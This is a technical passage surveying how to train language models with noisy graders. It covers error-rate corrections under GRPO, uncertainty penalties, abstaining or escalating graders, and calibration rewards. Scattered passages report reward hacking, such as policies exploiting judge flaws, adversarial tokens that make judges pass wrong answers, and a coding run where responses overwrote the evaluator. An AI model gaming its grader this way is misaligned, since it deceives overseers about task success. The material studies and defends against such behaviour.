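The trusted score is there because worse grading can raise the training reward. When Zhu and Kang trained a model on its own wrong answers, its average reward was 149% higher than when they trained it on correct answers. The model already tended to make those mistakes, so it had little to learn to earn the reward.

Grader error rates from the start and end of training are enough for readers to compare studies, but they may come too late for a developer who wants to stop a run before the policy finds a flaw in the grader.

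### Two ways to correct for known errors

Cai and colleagues start from the channel formula of the previous section, in which a response with intended reward r* earns FPR + J r* on average. Solving it for r* gives the backward correction, which replaces the grader's verdict r with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

With the audit's rates, the reward for a pass is (1 − 0.045)/0.762 = 1.25 and the reward for a failure is −0.045/0.762 = −0.06. A good response passes 80.7% of the time, so its average reward is 0.807 × 1.25 − 0.193 × 0.06 = 1, as intended. A bad response passes 4.5% of the time, so its average reward is 0.045 × 1.25 − 0.955 × 0.06 = 0, also as intended.

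A single reward can still be wrong, and the correction makes the error larger. The corrected rewards for a pass and a failure differ by 1/J, which is 1.31 here. For a grader with a false-positive rate of 40% and a false-negative rate of 50%, J is 0.1, so the reward is 6 for a pass and −4 for a failure. Training on such rewards is unstable, and a small error in estimating either rate changes the rewards considerably.

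The forward correction avoids dividing by J and needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies each response's contribution to the update by a weight:

$$w = \begin{cases} \text{FNR} = 0.19 & \text{for a pass} \\ \text{FNR} - 1 = -0.81 & \text{for a failure} \end{cases}$$

For a good response the average weight is 0.807 × 0.19 − 0.193 × 0.81 = 0. For a bad response it is 0.045 × 0.19 − 0.955 × 0.81, or about −0.76, which is −J. On average, then, the update leaves good responses alone and pushes bad ones down.

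This still teaches the policy to write good responses, because probabilities add up to 1 and pushing some down raises the others. To put it exactly, let g be the change in the policy's parameters that makes a response more likely. Averaged over the policy's own responses, g is zero, since no change can make all of them more likely. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[w\,g] = -J\,\mathbb{E}[(1-r^*)\,g] = J\,\mathbb{E}[r^*\,g]$$

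The right-hand side is J times the update that the intended reward would give. The false-positive rate affects only J, so a developer who doesn't know that rate can adjust the learning rate instead.

The derivation also shows that neither correction changes the average direction of the update. Because g averages to zero, adding a constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged. The forward weight is the grader's verdict minus a constant, and the backward reward is the verdict minus a constant, divided by J. So if the assumptions hold, the uncorrected verdicts already move the policy in the right direction on average, but more weakly. A correction can restore the strength of the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model, and it can change how much updates vary between batches. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a constant doesn't change the average update,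 but note that it does affect real updates, which use small batches and limit step size.

### Why group normalization cancels the correction

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any added constant, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any positive factor. A correction that only adds a constant and multiplies by a positive factor therefore has no effect if it is applied before these steps. The table shows this for a group of eight responses with three passes.

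| Reward before normalization | Pass | Failure | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1 | 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Backward | 1.25 | −0.06 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Forward | 0.19 | −0.81 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in the update. For the backward correction, they subtract the average value of the other responses in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number, but for the forward correction they subtract nothing. A group of eight failures provides no training signal in ordinary GRPO, whereas the forward correction assigns each failure a value of −0.81 and so makes all eight responses less likely.

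*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) uses the same backward correction but still subtracts the group's average. One version also drops the division by the standard deviation, as an existing variant called Dr. GRPO does. The other divides by an estimate of the intended rewards' standard deviation, which it calculates by subtracting the variance due to grading errors from the variance of the corrected rewards and taking the square root. In the audit example, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.413. False negatives account for 0.125 and false positives for 0.039, which leaves 0.249. That matches the variance of the intended rewards, 0.466 × 0.534. In a small group the variance estimate can be negative, so the paper sets a minimum.

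### Estimating the rates during training

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, which a program can re-estimate throughout training. Cai and colleagues send a random 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to TinyV, a small model that rechecks rejected answers, and multiply the number it overturns by ten to estimate the total. In the audit example, the program would send 60 of the 600 failures to TinyV. If TinyV overturned nine, the program would estimate 90 wrongly rejected responses and a false-negative rate of 90/(90 + 400) = 18.4%. This is slightly below the audit's 19.3% because it counts all 400 passes as good. To smooth out chance variation, the running average gives each new estimate a weight of 10% and the previous average a weight of 90%.

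The method takes little compute, but TinyV's own false positives can distort the estimate when the policy mostly fails. Suppose the checker correctly rejects 930 of 1,000 responses and correctly passes the other 70. If TinyV wrongly overturns 5% of the rejections, the estimate will be about 46 false negatives and a false-negative rate of 40%, when the true rate is zero.

Cai and colleagues' statistics suggest that this may have happened. In one run, appeals covered 9.3% of all responses. At a sampling rate of 10%, this implies that the checker rejected about 93% of all responses. TinyV overturned 27% of the appeals. If these averages held throughout, the estimated false-negative rate was almost 80%. That rate is hard to believe, because in their own test on competition problems the checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 answers from a larger model.

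El Mansouri and colleagues measured both rates once, before training, on 1,494 grade-school problems. Half came with correct answers and half with answers whose numbers they had changed. One reward model accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the right ones. Its error rates in training may differ, because a policy's mistakes are not the same kind as an altered number. They also show that the sample needed for a given relative accuracy grows with 1/J². The reward model they used for code had a J of 0.24, so it would need about ten times the sample that the grader in the audit example needs.

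### What the corrections gained

Both groups report large gains from correction when they inject the errors themselves. In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, the grader accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the answer's format. A small Qwen model averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training on the uncorrected rewards. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one.

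The errors in that test depended on format, so the result is some evidence that the corrections work even when their assumptions are not quite met. But J was positive for both formats, at 0.75 and 0.35, so the policy should have improved without any correction. It got worse, so something else must have hurt the uncorrected run, and the 14-point gain may partly reflect the different handling of groups.

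The forward correction also seems insensitive to the false-negative rate it assumes. When the true rate was 20%, results barely changed for assumed rates between 10% and 30%. This helps a developer who has only a rough estimate, but it also suggests that knowing the rate contributes little to the gain. The backward correction did worse when Cai and colleagues overestimated the error rates, because that makes the assumed J too small and the rewards too large.

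El Mansouri and colleagues injected errors into the rewards when training on GSM8K, with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%. A small Llama model reached 59.8% accuracy without the correction and 71.0% with it, compared with 65.7% when the rewards had no errors. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. A simpler possibility is that it helped by making the rewards larger. These runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction amounts to multiplying every reward by 1/0.7 = 1.43. That weakens the relative effect of the penalty for drift, and the error-free run might have gained from the same change.

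The gains with real graders are smaller. The table gives Cai and colleagues' average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Checker with appeals | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
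| Checker with appeals and forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

The correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. With eight attempts at each problem, two of the four models did slightly worse with the correction than with the checker alone. Appeals without the correction lowered accuracy for three of the four models, whereas TinyV reported a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points from rechecking rejections. One possible reason is that Cai and colleagues appealed only a tenth of the rejections, so two equally good answers could get different rewards.

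With real reward models on GSM8K, El Mansouri and colleagues gained 2.3 to 6.7 points when they did not divide by the standard deviation. On programming problems they gained 0.1 and 1.5 points. One of their comparisons suggests how much scores vary by chance. The backward correction cancels out under ordinary GRPO, so runs with and without it should receive the same updates. But with one reward model, the run with the correction scored 72.8% and the run without it scored 76.5%. They take the drop as evidence that the standard deviation needs adjusting too, and the version with that adjustment scored 79.1%. But if equivalent runs can differ by 3.7 points, a gain of 2.7 points could also be due to chance.

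### Where an average error rate is no help

Both corrections use the same pair of error rates for every prompt, so they fail when the errors depend on the prompt. If the answer key lists 0.668 when the correct answer is 1.497, J is negative for that prompt, even if it averages 0.76 across the dataset. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number cannot reverse the update for that prompt. Separate rates for each prompt could reverse it, but a developer who knew that J was negative there could correct the key instead.

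Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on mathematics problems, half of which were labeled with wrong answers, and gave it the true error rates. Neither it nor four other modified algorithms consistently improved on ordinary GRPO, and all five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels.

They found the same with human errors in a task that involved translating questions into database queries. In a sample of 600 training examples, they corrected 372 reference queries, with one author proposing corrections, a second checking them, and a third settling disputes. Across five models, training on the corrected examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the originals. Models trained on the originals with the forward correction were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on the corrected examples. Fixing wrong reference answers is therefore a better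 use of effort than estimating how many there are.

Errors that the policy can exploit violate the derivation's assumption that the bad responses that pass are a random selection of all bad responses. Suppose the 24 bad responses that passed in the audit all open with "As a seasoned analyst", and no other bad response does. The false-positive rate is then 100% for bad responses with that opening and zero for the rest, so the average of 4.5% describes neither group. The backward correction raises the reward for each of the 24 from 1 to 1.25. Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias equals the covariance between the grader's errors and the direction of the update. This covariance is large when the errors follow a feature that the policy can learn to produce.

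An audit can reveal this if the developer reads the errors as well as counting them. If most of the 12 wrong passes share an opening, a format or a length, the grader needs repair. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable false positive, but one group did try repairing the judge by training it further on the tokens that had made it pass wrong answers. This cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that the original judge had caused. A new search still found tokens that made the repaired judges pass 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers.

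## Letting the grader's doubt count in the reward

Suppose a judge gives one response a 55% chance of meeting a criterion and another a 99% chance. Both pass and earn a reward of 1. But if the judge's probabilities are calibrated, 45 in 100 responses like the first fail the criterion, compared with one in 100 like the second. Correcting for the judge's average error rates doesn't restore this difference, because the correction treats all passes alike.

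### Missing evidence and real disagreement

A judge can be unsure because it lacks information, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, or because the question has no agreed answer, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a judge that has not seen the note on when the restriction on a company's cash ends may answer 0.5 when asked whether a response treats that cash correctly, and reading the note would settle the question. The judge may also answer 0.5 when asked whether the company's liquidity is adequate, even after reading everything, because experienced analysts disagree.

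When the grader is unsure because evidence is missing, the developer should supply it or use a grader that knows more. Neither helps much when people disagree about what is good. In that case, the developer can choose a standard and write it into the criterion, or accept a score of 0.5 as a fair description of divided opinion.

Several judges together can give a hint about which kind of doubt is present. If judge i gives a probability pᵢ and the average is p̄, the total variance of the verdict splits into two parts:

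$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) + \text{variance of } p_i$$

If four judges all answer 0.5, the total is 0.25, and all of it comes from the first part because each judge is unsure. If two answer 0.95 and two answer 0.05, the total is still 0.25, but 0.20 of it comes from the second part because the judges are sure and contradict each other. When the judges are copies of one model trained on the same data with different random seeds, the second part mostly reflects a lack of data. When the judges come from different companies, the second part may also reflect different standards, which more data would not remove.

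Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, separate the two kinds of doubt within a single preference model, which compares two responses to a prompt. One output is close to zero when people would be split between the responses. The other starts at 1 and grows as the pair becomes less like the pairs the model was trained on. They treat only the second as doubt that a better judge could remove.

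### Measuring the spread

To penalize doubt, a developer needs a measure of how uncertain each score is. She can train several reward models and use the standard deviation of their scores. A Bayesian last layer takes less compute because it keeps one language model fixed and estimates a range of plausible weights only for the final step, which turns the model's internal representation into a score. The resulting spread is large for responses unlike those in the training comparisons. She can also run one judge several times, but this only measures how much its verdicts vary by chance, so the spread will be zero if a phrase in the response causes the same error every time.

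The spread of preference models' scores can be meaningless unless the developer first puts the scores on a common scale. Suppose three models score response A at 2, 5 and −1, and response B at 1.5, 4.5 and −1.5. The scores for A have a standard deviation of 3, yet all three models prefer A by 0.5. Only the differences between a model's scores are meaningful, so the developer has to center each model's scores or measure the spread of the differences.

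*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods: an ensemble of small scoring networks on top of a fixed language model, an ensemble of lightly retrained models, random dropout of parts of one model, and a Bayesian last layer. A method scores higher for being confident when it ranks a pair of responses correctly and lower for being confident when it ranks them incorrectly. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small scoring networks on one of the three training datasets. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained to score responses. The tests used fixed sets of responses, so they don't show which method would best protect a policy in training.

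### Paying less for doubtful scores

Researchers tried several ways to combine an ensemble's scores in 2023. Coste and colleagues compared the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance, and found that the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three follow from one formula. Treat the score r as uncertain, and set the reward to

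$$\tilde r = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda r}\big]$$

The exponential is larger for low scores, so they count for more in the average. A larger λ makes the reward more cautious. The formula approaches the ordinary mean as λ approaches zero, and the lowest score as λ grows without limit.

If r follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes very simple. Multiplying the normal density by the exponential adds −λr to its exponent, and completing the square gives

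$$-\lambda r - \frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac{(r-\mu+\lambda\sigma^2)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \lambda\mu + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

The first term on the right is another normal curve of the same width, so it integrates to one and drops out. Only the last two terms remain in the logarithm, and dividing them by −λ gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sigma^2$$

With λ = 2, a response with a mean score of 0.80 and a spread of 0.30 gets a reward of 0.80 − 0.09 = 0.71. Another with a mean of 0.74 and a spread of 0.05 gets 0.74 − 0.0025 = 0.7375. The penalty reverses their order, so the policy learns more from the response with the lower but more certain mean score.

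The shortcut can be very inaccurate when the scores form two clusters. Suppose eight judges give a response 0.9 and two, who noticed an invented cause, give it 0.1. With λ = 2, the exact formula gives 0.61 and the shortcut gives 0.64. With λ = 20, the exact formula gives 0.18, but the shortcut gives −0.28, which is lower than any judge's score.

A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the spread. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true value. For the response with a spread of 0.30, the penalty could easily be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.15, so the response could rank above or below the one at 0.7375.

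Hahami and colleagues suggest a default of λ = 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. This leaves the developer one less number to tune, but it can make the penalty for the grader's uncertainty enormous. If β is 0.01, λ is 100, and a spread of 0.30 subtracts 4.5 points on a scale from 0 to 1. They note that λ doesn't have to depend on β, and choosing it separately is better when the drift penalty is weak. Their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test the default.

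A single pass-or-fail criterion may not need a penalty for uncertainty. If a judge's 0.55 probability of a pass is calibrated, a soft reward of 0.55 already accounts for the doubt. Putting such probabilities through the exponential formula lowers the rewards without changing their order. A penalty becomes useful when the probability is itself uncertain, for example when five judges give very different estimates.

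Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the score alone and adjust the drift penalty instead. For each response y they maximize

$$r - \sigma^2 \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the policy and π₀ the original model. The more doubtful the score, the harder it is to move the policy toward the response. With spreads of 0.30 and 0.05, the pull toward the original model is 36 times as strong for the first response as for the second.

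In each of seven setups, they trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with an ordinary drift penalty. Average quality did not differ significantly in any setup, but the policies trained with the new method varied less. In the setup that used ten small reward models to train GPT-2, a small, old language model, the share of policies that ended no better than the original fell from 29% to 5%. That share also fell in the other six setups, but three of those reductions (48% to 41%, and 29% to 24% twice) could easily be due to chance with 80 policies per method, although the paper reports them as significant.

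The GPT-2 result is the most informative because a larger reward model measured the final quality. In the other setups, a judge gave each response a range of scores. The training reward was drawn at random from that range and the midpoint counted as the true quality, so the errors were random by design and a policy had no flaw to exploit. Banerjee and colleagues also found that the advantage shrank when the judge's ranges became more alike. An uncertainty penalty can only help if the grader is more doubtful about some responses than others.

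### Letting the grader abstain

A developer may also let the grader answer "undecided". She then has to choose what reward an undecided response earns. Suppose a group of eight responses has three passes, three failures and two undecided.

- If the undecided responses score 0, they get −0.77, the same as the failures, and the passes get +1.29.
- If they score 0.5, they get 0, while passes and failures get +1.15 and −1.15.
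- If the developer leaves them out, passes and failures get +1 and −1, and the policy learns nothing from the other two.

Scoring undecided responses 0.5 is neutral here only because this group has as many passes as failures. The table shows the advantage of an undecided response in other groups.

| Group of eight | Undecided scores 0 | Undecided scores 0.5 | Undecided left out |
|---|---|---|---|
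| 3 passes, 3 failures, 2 undecided | −0.77 | 0 | no update |
| 6 failures, 2 undecided | 0 | +1.73 | no update |
| 6 passes, 2 undecided | −1.73 | −1.73 | no update |

In the second row, the undecided responses get the same as two passes would have got, because dividing by the standard deviation turns half credit into full credit when nothing in the group passes. On hard prompts, the policy would learn to write answers that the judge cannot assess. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) runs into this problem when rewarding a policy for answering "I don't know", and avoids it by subtracting the group's average without dividing. This would give an undecided response in the second row +0.375, half of the +0.75 that a pass would get.

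Leaving out undecided responses replaces this problem with a weaker version of it. Training still discourages bad answers that the grader recognizes, but not bad answers that leave it undecided, so these can become more common. A developer should track how often the grader abstains. If it abstains because the response is vague, the response should fail, since clarity is part of what the developer wants. If it abstains because it lacks a necessary document or expertise, leaving the response out is fairer, since the policy didn't cause the abstention.

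The choice rests mostly on such arithmetic, because few studies have tested abstaining graders inside training. Gupta and Joshi list ten kinds of remedy for grader errors from 58 studies, and none is an abstaining grader. The closest test is Xu and colleagues' experiment, in which a strong judge could call two responses tied. A tie counted as no difference in reward, so that comparison did not move the policy. But they did not run the same training without ties, so the experiment doesn't show whether ties helped.

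### Weighting by confidence

When the grader is unsure of a score, a confidence weight leaves the score unchanged but moves the response's advantage closer to zero, so the policy learns less from it. A penalty for doubt lowers the score instead. If the score was already low, the policy then learns more strongly to avoid a response that may be good.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, design such a weight for GRPO. Their reward model predicts a range for each score, and they widen or narrow the ranges until 90% of the true scores in a separate sample fall inside. They convert each range into a noise level nᵢ, and estimate how much the true scores vary, s², by subtracting the average noise variance from the group's variance. The advantage becomes

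$$\tilde A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2+n_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}$$

The first fraction is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

In the paper's example, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise response scores 8, and a wordy one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The group of four averages 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the wordy response an advantage of +1.66 and the concise one −0.15. If the noise level is 10 for the wordy response and 1 for the other three, the weighted advantages are about +0.40 for the wordy response and −0.22 for the concise one. The wordy response loses most of its influence, but the concise one is still below average because the formula keeps the ordinary group mean, which the score of 20 pulls up. A mean that gave noisy scores less weight would be about 5.4, which would put the concise response above average. The formula also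 computes noise from the full width of the range instead of half, which makes the noise variance four times too large.

Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only the reward model's predictions, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work. On one dataset, the mean squared error was 0.387 for the half of responses with the narrowest ranges, compared with 0.611 for a random half scored by a model without uncertainty estimates. This shows that the ranges help identify reliable scores.

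Training experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey give better evidence for weighting, although they used simpler weights. In one experiment, the policy trained on its own majority answer, and a solution-checking tool gave some votes extra weight. Only 25% to 39% of the solutions the tool approved were correct, but weighted voting still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the solutions the tool rejected made results worse.

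Suppose six responses give the correct ratio, 1.497, and two give 0.668, but the tool approves only one response, a 0.668. If the developer discards the unapproved responses, 0.668 becomes the label. If she instead counts the approved response as three votes, 1.497 still wins by six votes to four. Weighting votes this way can let a weak signal decide a close vote without overruling a clear majority.

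Signs of cheating can also reduce a response's weight. In the coding experiment where nearly all responses cheated by overwriting the evaluator, researchers found a pattern in the policy's internal activity that accompanied the shortcut. They shrank the advantage of responses that showed the pattern strongly. The share of responses that cheated fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, though the model still cheated about twice as often as it solved a problem.

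### Sending doubtful cases to a better grader

When the doubt comes from missing knowledge, a better grader can remove it, and using one is practical if it grades only the doubtful cases. Xu and colleagues used a fast preference model based on Llama-3.1-8B and sent the pairs least like its training data to the stronger DeepSeek-R1. To test whether the choice of pairs mattered, they also tried sending a similar number of randomly chosen pairs.

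On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known preferences, the fast model was right 87.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 92.3%. Sending the most doubtful 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 91.6%, compared with 89.1% when the same share was chosen at random. Comparing equal numbers of calls slightly overstates the benefit of choosing by doubt, because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on doubtful pairs. But choosing by doubt was also more accurate when the time was equal: in about 540 seconds, the system could send 24.1% of pairs chosen by doubt, for 90.6% accuracy, or 42.5% chosen at random, for 89.1%.

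They then trained a policy on about 20,000 prompts. The table gives its results on three benchmarks of open-ended instructions.

| Grader in training | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| Fast model only | none | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Judge for doubtful pairs | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
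| Judge for random pairs | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Choosing by doubt did best on all three, but the margins are small. Another run, which sent 6.4% of pairs to the judge at random, scored 26.5% on Arena-Hard, lower than the run that never used the judge. That is hard to explain unless chance alone can move the score by a point or more.

The method also discards the stronger judge's doubt by treating its verdict as almost certain unless it calls a tie. If "almost certain" means 99%, the verdict moves the policy more than five times as much as a 70% preference from the fast model. A developer could keep this doubt too by asking the judge for a probability.

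Sometimes the same judge only needs more evidence. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge of agents that operate graphical interfaces to decide whether to give a verdict at once or first send out a probe to gather more evidence. Skipping the probe raises both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one. Leaving a case unresolved gets the lowest reward of all. This discourages endless probing, but when there is no more evidence to gather, it also rewards the judge more for guessing than for leaving the case unresolved, and the guess then enters the policy's reward as an ordinary verdict.

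Which cases are sent can matter more than how many. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a policy trained on its own majority answers and the developers obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. These labels prevented collapse when the developers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### When the graders agree and are wrong

All of these methods miss errors that the graders share, and leading judges have many errors in common. If five judges all believe an invented cause for the inventory build-up, their spread is close to zero, and the response gets no penalty or further review. Training can make this worse, because a reward that subtracts the spread favors whatever the graders agree on, including their common mistakes. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues noted that ensemble members can share errors, and concluded that ensembles "mitigate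 but do not eliminate reward hacking". Taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the average when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

Adding a program or a person helps more than adding another similar model, as it does in an audit. Some methods adjust the votes for shared errors, but Gupta and Joshi found no test of them in training.

A penalty can also discourage unusual good answers. Suppose a response points out that the company's lender can cancel its credit line if the ratio falls below 1.4. This may be the most useful point about the company's liquidity, but judges who rarely see such an argument may give it very different scores. With a mean of 0.80 and a spread of 0.30, it would rank below a routine answer at 0.74 after the penalty. Over many updates, the policy would learn to write what the judges find familiar. Banerjee and colleagues' policies did not lose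 average quality, but that is weak evidence about rare good answers, particularly as most of their noise was random. A developer who values such answers should send those with high but uncertain scores to an expert before penalizing them.

The size of the penalty also depends on calibration. If the ensemble reports a spread of 0.30 for the response at 0.80 but the true spread is 0.15, the penalty is four times too large, because it grows with the square of the spread. With the correct spread, the response would get 0.7775 and beat the one at 0.7375. To check calibration, the developer can have accountants score a sample of responses with a reported spread near 0.30. If the ensemble is well calibrated, their scores should typically differ from its average by about 0.30. She needs to repeat the check during training, since Pan and colleagues warn that their ranges may become unreliable once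 the policy's responses no longer resemble the calibration sample.

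## Rewarding the model for stating its own uncertainty

A policy can also be unsure of its own answer. A pass-or-fail reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the policy read it in the accounts or guessed. A designer can instead let the policy decline to answer, or ask it to state how likely its answer is to be right, and then choose a reward that gives the policy a higher expected score for being honest.

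### Why pass-or-fail rewards encourage guessing

Suppose the question is in which month the restriction on the company's cash ends, and the documents don't contain the answer. A guess that is right one time in eight earns an average reward of 0.125, while "I don't know" earns 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) states more generally that if every answer scores 1 or 0 and abstaining scores 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

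GRPO makes this worse. A lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only correct answer in a group of eight, but every answer gets an advantage of 0 if the policy can answer reliably and gets all eight right.

Kalai and colleagues use this result to explain why models still state falsehoods confidently despite extensive training meant to prevent this. Learning to predict text leaves a model with errors about facts that appear only once or twice in its data, such as a stranger's birthday. Developers then choose models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

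*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors. Grading on accuracy therefore rewards guessing, but neither paper measures how much hallucination this causes.

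### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the answer is right with probability p, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p > t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) A policy that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.6.

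The designer could instead give 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This version only shifts and rescales the first, so both produce the same advantages under GRPO.

Stating the threshold lets one policy adapt to the stakes. It can guess freely in a brainstorming session and abstain more when a lender will rely on the answer. A developer can check whether it does this by comparing its accuracy and error rate at several thresholds, without asking for a probability.

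However, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the penalty. Suppose seven responses in a group abstain and one answers. The answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, because the division scales a gain of 1 point and a loss of 3 to the same size. Answering then has a positive expected reward above 50% confidence instead of 75%. Subtracting the group's average without dividing preserves the 75% threshold.

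### Proper scoring rules

A stated probability is more useful than an abstention because readers can apply their own thresholds. But the obvious reward, which adds the stated confidence q when the answer is right and subtracts q when it is wrong, encourages overconfidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is q(2p − 1), so the policy maximizes its reward by reporting 100% whenever p is above 0.5.

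A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best average score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between q and the outcome a, where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is zero only when q = p, so reporting the true probability minimizes the average penalty. A policy that is right 90% of the time has an average penalty of 0.09 if it reports 0.9 and 0.10 if it reports 1. If it reports 0.5, its penalty is always 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives as the score of a forecaster with no skill.

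If the Brier score were the only reward, it would push a policy that chooses its own answers toward deliberately wrong ones. When the policy reports its confidence honestly, the average penalty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that its answer is correct. This penalty is zero when p is 1, but also when p is 0. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 therefore scores better than an honest answer that is 90% likely to be right.

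### Adding the Brier score to correctness

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this problem by adding a reward for correctness:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 50% confidence the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. If the policy honestly reports its probability p of being right, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The policy therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability.

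This reward turns out to be an average over confidence targets. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that weighting Kalai and colleagues' scores over all thresholds gives rewards of this kind. To get Damani and colleagues' version, draw the threshold t at random with density 2(1 − t), and let the policy answer whenever q exceeds t. A right answer then earns

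$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2$$

and a wrong one loses the integral of 2t from 0 to q, which is q². Low thresholds carry more weight than high ones, so a designer who cares mostly about high-stakes answers could choose a different weighting.

To test their reward, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of those paragraphs, so the model often had to guess. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence. The table reports calibration error, which they calculated by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin.

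| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

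The policy trained only on correctness was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error a model with that accuracy would have if it claimed certainty about every answer. Its calibration on HotpotQA was still better than before training, because its accuracy had risen toward its confidence. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse.

As with a judge's scores, stated confidence can have a low calibration error without being informative. A policy that always gave 62% as its confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.235. The trained policy scored 0.21, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

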